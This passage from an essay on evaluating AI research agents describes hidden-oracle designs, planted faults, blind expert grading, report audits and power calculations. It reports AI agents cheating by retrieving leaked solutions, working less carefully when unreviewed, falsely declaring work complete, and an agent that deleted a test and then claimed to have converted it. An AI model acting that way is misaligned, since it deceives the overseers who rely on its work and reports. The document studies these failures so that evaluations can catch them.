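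Such precautions matter because leaked answers can raise scores. In the Qwen team's training runs, one model retrieved a ready-made solution in only 4% of attempts, but it solved 72% of the tasks where it did so, compared with 60% overall. After the team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agents' behaviour, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 29% to under 1%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%.

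A low score can also result from a flawed task. The Qwen team found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions. An evaluator who hides the oracle should therefore have someone check that the task description contains everything the oracle will test.

### Run matched tasks with and without the oracle

An agent's score on a task without an oracle does not show how much the missing oracle mattered, because the task may simply be hard. An evaluator can measure the oracle's effect by running the same model twice on the same task with the same tools and budget, supplying the oracle in only one run, and grading both runs with tests the agent never sees. The Microsoft data-table experiment came close to this design, but it graded agents with the tests some of them had used.

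The same approach can work for research. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) gives agents varying amounts of the code behind published papers. The tasks range from running the existing code to writing all of it from the paper's description and then running it. The evaluator can compare each result with the published one and see how quickly success falls as the agent gets less help. But removing code gives the agent more work as well as less to compare with, so a fall in success would not isolate the effect of the oracle.

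An evaluator can also detect whether an agent works less carefully when it expects nobody to check, by varying what the agent is told about review. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes Xinya Du's study of 855 Claude Code sessions, which kept the model and tasks the same. Du told some agents that their code would become training data for a new model, and told some of these that no human would review it. Du told other agents that a senior engineer would check every line. A separate program scored the code, so the results did not depend on the agents' own claims.

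Matched versions of a task can easily differ in more than the oracle, as they did in the Microsoft experiment. Equalising the instructions is fairly simple, but equalising the effort is harder, because forcing an agent to continue when it would otherwise finish changes the task.

### Wait for the answer

Some questions have no answer when the agent works on them but will have one later. The evaluator records the agent's forecast, waits for the result and then compares the two.

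In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models predict study results from the plans that economists register before they run a study. A plan might be to test whether cash grants raise school attendance. The models predicted the size of each effect, and Vivalt compared the predictions with results released after the models' training data ended. The predictions were substantially better than assuming no effect or the average effect in other papers.

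Vivalt had 3,068 effects to forecast, but they came from only 39 papers. Effects from the same paper tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated effects. With m effects per paper and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Since m is about 79, even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 3,068 effects to the equivalent of about 350 unrelated ones. Samples are also smaller for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, because fewer results have come out since their training ended, and a model may be out of date by the time enough have accumulated.

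Luck limits how accurate a forecast can be. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, also asks models to predict the scores that experiments will get. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. They estimate that even an ideal forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, while predicting the best score so far gave an error of 0.561. Without the lower limit, an evaluator might mistake error caused by random variation for poor forecasting.

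Leaks of later information are a further problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares models under three conditions: without extra information, with information from before a cut-off date, and with later information as well. Any improvement from the second condition to the third shows how much later evidence helps. The safest method, which *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends for future work, is to fix the scoring rules in advance and to freeze and timestamp the model, its inputs and its forecasts before anyone collects the papers that will provide the answers.

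A correct forecast can still come with a bad explanation. *Predictive Credit* (2026) tests explanations by how much they improve forecasts of new experiments. It compares a case's own explanation with one from elsewhere. If both help equally, the case's own explanation probably contains little that is specific to it. Evaluators can therefore score part of what an expert would otherwise have to judge by reading.

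### Can models complete safety papers?

In 2026, researchers tested models' judgement about AI safety research by hiding parts of four published papers. They kept each paper's main finding and removed the follow-up experiments. Each model could then propose up to 64 experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal was essentially the same as a hidden experiment. The judge ignored the outcomes the models predicted, so the test measured how well they chose experiments rather than how well they forecast results.

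Results varied more between papers than between models. With 64 proposals each, the models together found 10 of the 12 hidden experiments in a paper about whether models notice text that someone else has inserted into their answers, but only 2 of 7 in a paper about models that misbehave in certain contexts. The other five all concerned inoculation prompting, which no model connected to the paper's topic. The technique is to request bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later.

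The test does not penalise a model for wasted proposals, and it gives no credit for a good experiment that the paper's authors did not run. For example, one model suggested giving a tester only the finished model, to see whether the tester could discover what triggers the misbehaviour. The researchers thought this and other unmatched proposals were reasonable, but none received credit. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts what particular people did, which only partly reflects good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had equal or higher averages than the newer Claude Fable 5 on all four papers, but each model had only four runs per paper and the margins of error were wide, so this is weak evidence that Sonnet plans research better.

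The researchers also asked each model whether it recognised the papers. Claude Haiku 4.5 said it recognised one, but a reader pointed out that this paper had appeared about two months after Haiku's release. Asking a model what it remembers is therefore a poor way to detect leaks. The reader suggested giving the model only a paper's title and authors, asking for details of the paper, and comparing the answers with an older model's guesses.

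### Plant a fault or remove something

An evaluator can also create a question with a known answer by damaging sound work. The agent gets the damaged version and a realistic job, such as reviewing it or confirming it is complete. A hidden test shows whether the agent repaired the damage. In one part of Du's study, for example, the agent had to find a single bug planted in a script that trains a small language model.

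Evaluators also need cases without faults, because an agent that reports a fault everywhere would find every planted one. Microsoft (2026) recommends using both kinds of case to test a tool that finds unused code. The tester adds a package that nothing uses, which the tool should report, and code that the program loads indirectly, which the tool should not report.

assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a study by Rank One Labs, removed checks from real code. It began with an actual mistake in the company's product, where a report had declared a migration finished although some of the old code was still in use. The researchers gave agents a finished refactor, meaning code that someone has reorganised without intending to change what it does. They had removed one check on the program's behaviour, such as a rule that rejects an invalid request. The agents also received a log in which an earlier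 session had supposedly written the code and declared it complete.

| What the agent reviewed | Sessions in which it restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new files, with old and new versions side by side in the log | 36 of 36 |
| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| A real move that also reshaped the code | 0 of 11 |
| A real 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |

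When code had only moved, an agent could compare the two versions line by line and see what was missing. In a rewrite, it had to work out what the old code did and find where the new code did the same thing. The 11 successes on a rewrite with matching rules fit this explanation, but Rank One Labs cautions that the sessions do not isolate the cause. The 0 of 11 result is less informative than it looks, because limits on which files the agents could edit prevented a correct repair. The agents could still have reported the missing check, but in ten of the 11 sessions they declared the work complete.

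The result depends largely on how hard the planted faults are to find. An evaluator who planted faults only in moved code would have concluded that agents almost never miss anything. Nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble the ones agents will meet in practice. The 74 sessions also covered 12 models but only one rewrite, with three different omissions. Agents failed all 23 times on the omission that removed a new fix instead of an old behaviour. The study shows that agents can miss such omissions very often, but it can't give a general rate.

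The method transfers easily to safety research. An evaluator could take a sound experiment, let some of the test questions leak into the training data, and ask an agent whether the conclusion holds. But someone has to think of each flaw before planting it, so the method can't test whether an agent would catch mistakes that nobody has thought of.

### Have experts judge without knowing whose work it is

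For work such as an overall safety plan, expert judgement may be the only oracle. To use it well, an evaluator can take these steps:

1. Write down what counts as acceptable before anyone sees the work.
2. Put all submissions in the same format and remove anything that shows whether a person or an agent wrote them, or which version of the task they came from.
3. Mix in human work as a baseline for strictness, as METR did in its review by maintainers, along with some submissions whose quality is already known.
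4. Have at least two experts judge each submission separately, before they discuss it.

A rubric, a list of criteria scored separately, can make judgements more consistent. Scale Labs' refactoring benchmark combines tests with a rubric that covers maintainability and documentation, according to TestingCatalog's *Scale Labs debuts new refactoring leaderboard*. With a research rubric, a judge might check whether a report considers the most likely alternative explanation and includes an experiment that could rule it out. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. An agent that knows the criteria can also write a section for each one without doing good research, much as a coding agent can write code just to pass its tests.

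The evaluator should report how often the experts agree, after allowing for chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose 60% of the submissions are good, and each of two experts accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 64% of the time. Each accepts 60% of all submissions, so they would agree 52% of the time if they accepted that share at random. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.25, which most researchers would consider poor. A high kappa doesn't prove the experts are right, since they may share a mistaken assumption.

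### Compare the agent's report with what it did

Evaluators can test an agent's honesty even when they cannot judge its conclusions. The evaluator asks the agent for a completion report that lists what it finished, what it left out and what it could not check. An auditor then compares the report with the log and files, and counts the false claims and serious omissions.

*Veritas* gives an example of why an agent's log alone is not enough to verify its work. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, and only the booking database shows whether it did. Auditors should therefore look for evidence that the agent could not produce just by writing it.

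*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for such differences in 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling in about 2% of them. In one case, an agent had to update a set of tests and deleted one it could not convert. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but its final report said it had converted the tests. A 2% rate is low for a single task, but if it applied to each of 50 independent pieces of a research project, the chance of at least one severely oversold result would be about 64%.

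Agents leave things out of their reports much more often than they make false claims, and omissions are harder to judge. According to Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the reports from 5,851 sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven. This figure alone does not show a problem, because a useful report has to leave out most routine actions. More worryingly, the reports drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in sessions where the agent had abandoned it. However, the study's own validation check failed, and the researchers did not conclude that the reports were false.

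Agents can make audits easier by recording evidence as they work. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (baby steps, 2026) describes a method for decisions that no program can check. The agent writes a file with the inputs it used and its reasons for the decision. A program confirms that the inputs are accurate and flags the decision for review if they change. Later reviewers, including better models, can then reconsider the reasoning.

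The audit shows evaluators how far they can rely on an agent's account of its work. An accurate account can still describe bad research, so they need one of the other designs to judge the research itself.

### How many tasks would an evaluation need?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agents do better research when they have an oracle to consult. The true success rates are 80% with the oracle and 60% without it. The evaluator gives each group its own randomly assigned tasks and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), using the usual 5% significance level. The number of tasks each group needs is roughly

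n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the evaluator sees, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. With perfect grading, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24)/0.04, or about 80 tasks in each group.

Now suppose that the graders are the experts described above, who accept 80% of good work and 30% of bad work. The evaluator sees these acceptance rates:

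With the oracle: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

Without the oracle: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

The visible gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two acceptance rates, so it shrinks from 20 points to 20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 10. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed, which here rises about 4.5 times, to 350 in each group.

| Grading | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Visible gap | Tasks per group |
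|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 20 points | About 80 |
| Strong expert | 90% | 10% | 16 points | About 130 |
| Expert in the example | 80% | 30% | 10 points | About 350 |
| Majority of three such experts | 90% | 22% | 14 points | About 180 |
| Weak grader | 70% | 50% | 4 points | About 2,300 |

Having three experts grade each task nearly halves the number of tasks needed but increases the number of gradings from about 350 to 540 in each group. That is worthwhile if running the agent costs much more than grading its work, as it might on a project that lasts for days. The calculation assumes that the experts make independent mistakes, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

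Running the same tasks under both conditions can further reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose agents succeed under both conditions on 58% of tasks, only with the oracle on 22%, and only without it on 2%, and fail under both on 18%. The overall success rates are still 80% and 60%, but with perfect grading, about 45 tasks, each run twice, would now be enough. Fewer tasks are needed because comparing each task with itself removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

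Graders who treat the two groups differently can bias the comparison, and adding more tasks won't correct this. Suppose agents without an oracle write more polished reports on their failed work, so that experts accept 55% of it instead of 30%. The visible success rate without the oracle is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55%, or 70%, the same as with it. The evaluator would miss the real 20-point difference, and a larger study would only make them more confident in the wrong answer. Greenblatt's experience with agents whose worse runs looked better to reviewers suggests that this could happen in practice.

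Submissions of known quality can reveal such errors. If the graders' acceptance rates are known, the evaluator can recover the true success rate:

true rate = (visible rate − bad work accepted) / (good work accepted − bad work accepted)

For the group with the oracle, this gives (70% − 30%)/(80% − 30%), or 80%. But the evaluator must estimate the acceptance rates from a limited sample. If experts wrongly accept 15 of 50 submissions known to be bad, their true rate could be from about 18% to 45%. An observed gap of 10 points could then reflect a true gap of 16 to 29 points, before allowing for other uncertainty. The known-bad submissions also need to resemble the agents' real failures, and the evaluator should estimate the rates separately for each group.

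### What no design removes

All of these designs depend on someone finding out the answer or on experts being able to recognise it, and tasks that meet this condition may differ from those that don't. For example, a task can have a hidden test suite only if its requirements are clear enough to test. Developers have probably trained models on similar tasks, because a program can score them. An agent may learn good habits from this training and use them when the tests are hidden, but still lack them on kinds of questions that nobody has ever scored.

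Forecasting has the same limitation, because evaluators can score predictions about experiments that people will run, but not about experiments too dangerous to run. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* shows that being good at one kind of scientific work does not guarantee being good at another, even when evaluators can score both.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks when it can consult the oracle and on 60% of the same tasks when the evaluator hides it. This result doesn't establish the agent's success rate on tasks that have never had an oracle, which could be 60% or 20%. Evaluators could make the hidden-oracle tasks vaguer and less like anything in the training data, and measure how quickly the score falls. But they would still have to extrapolate from the vaguest tasks they can grade to tasks they can't.
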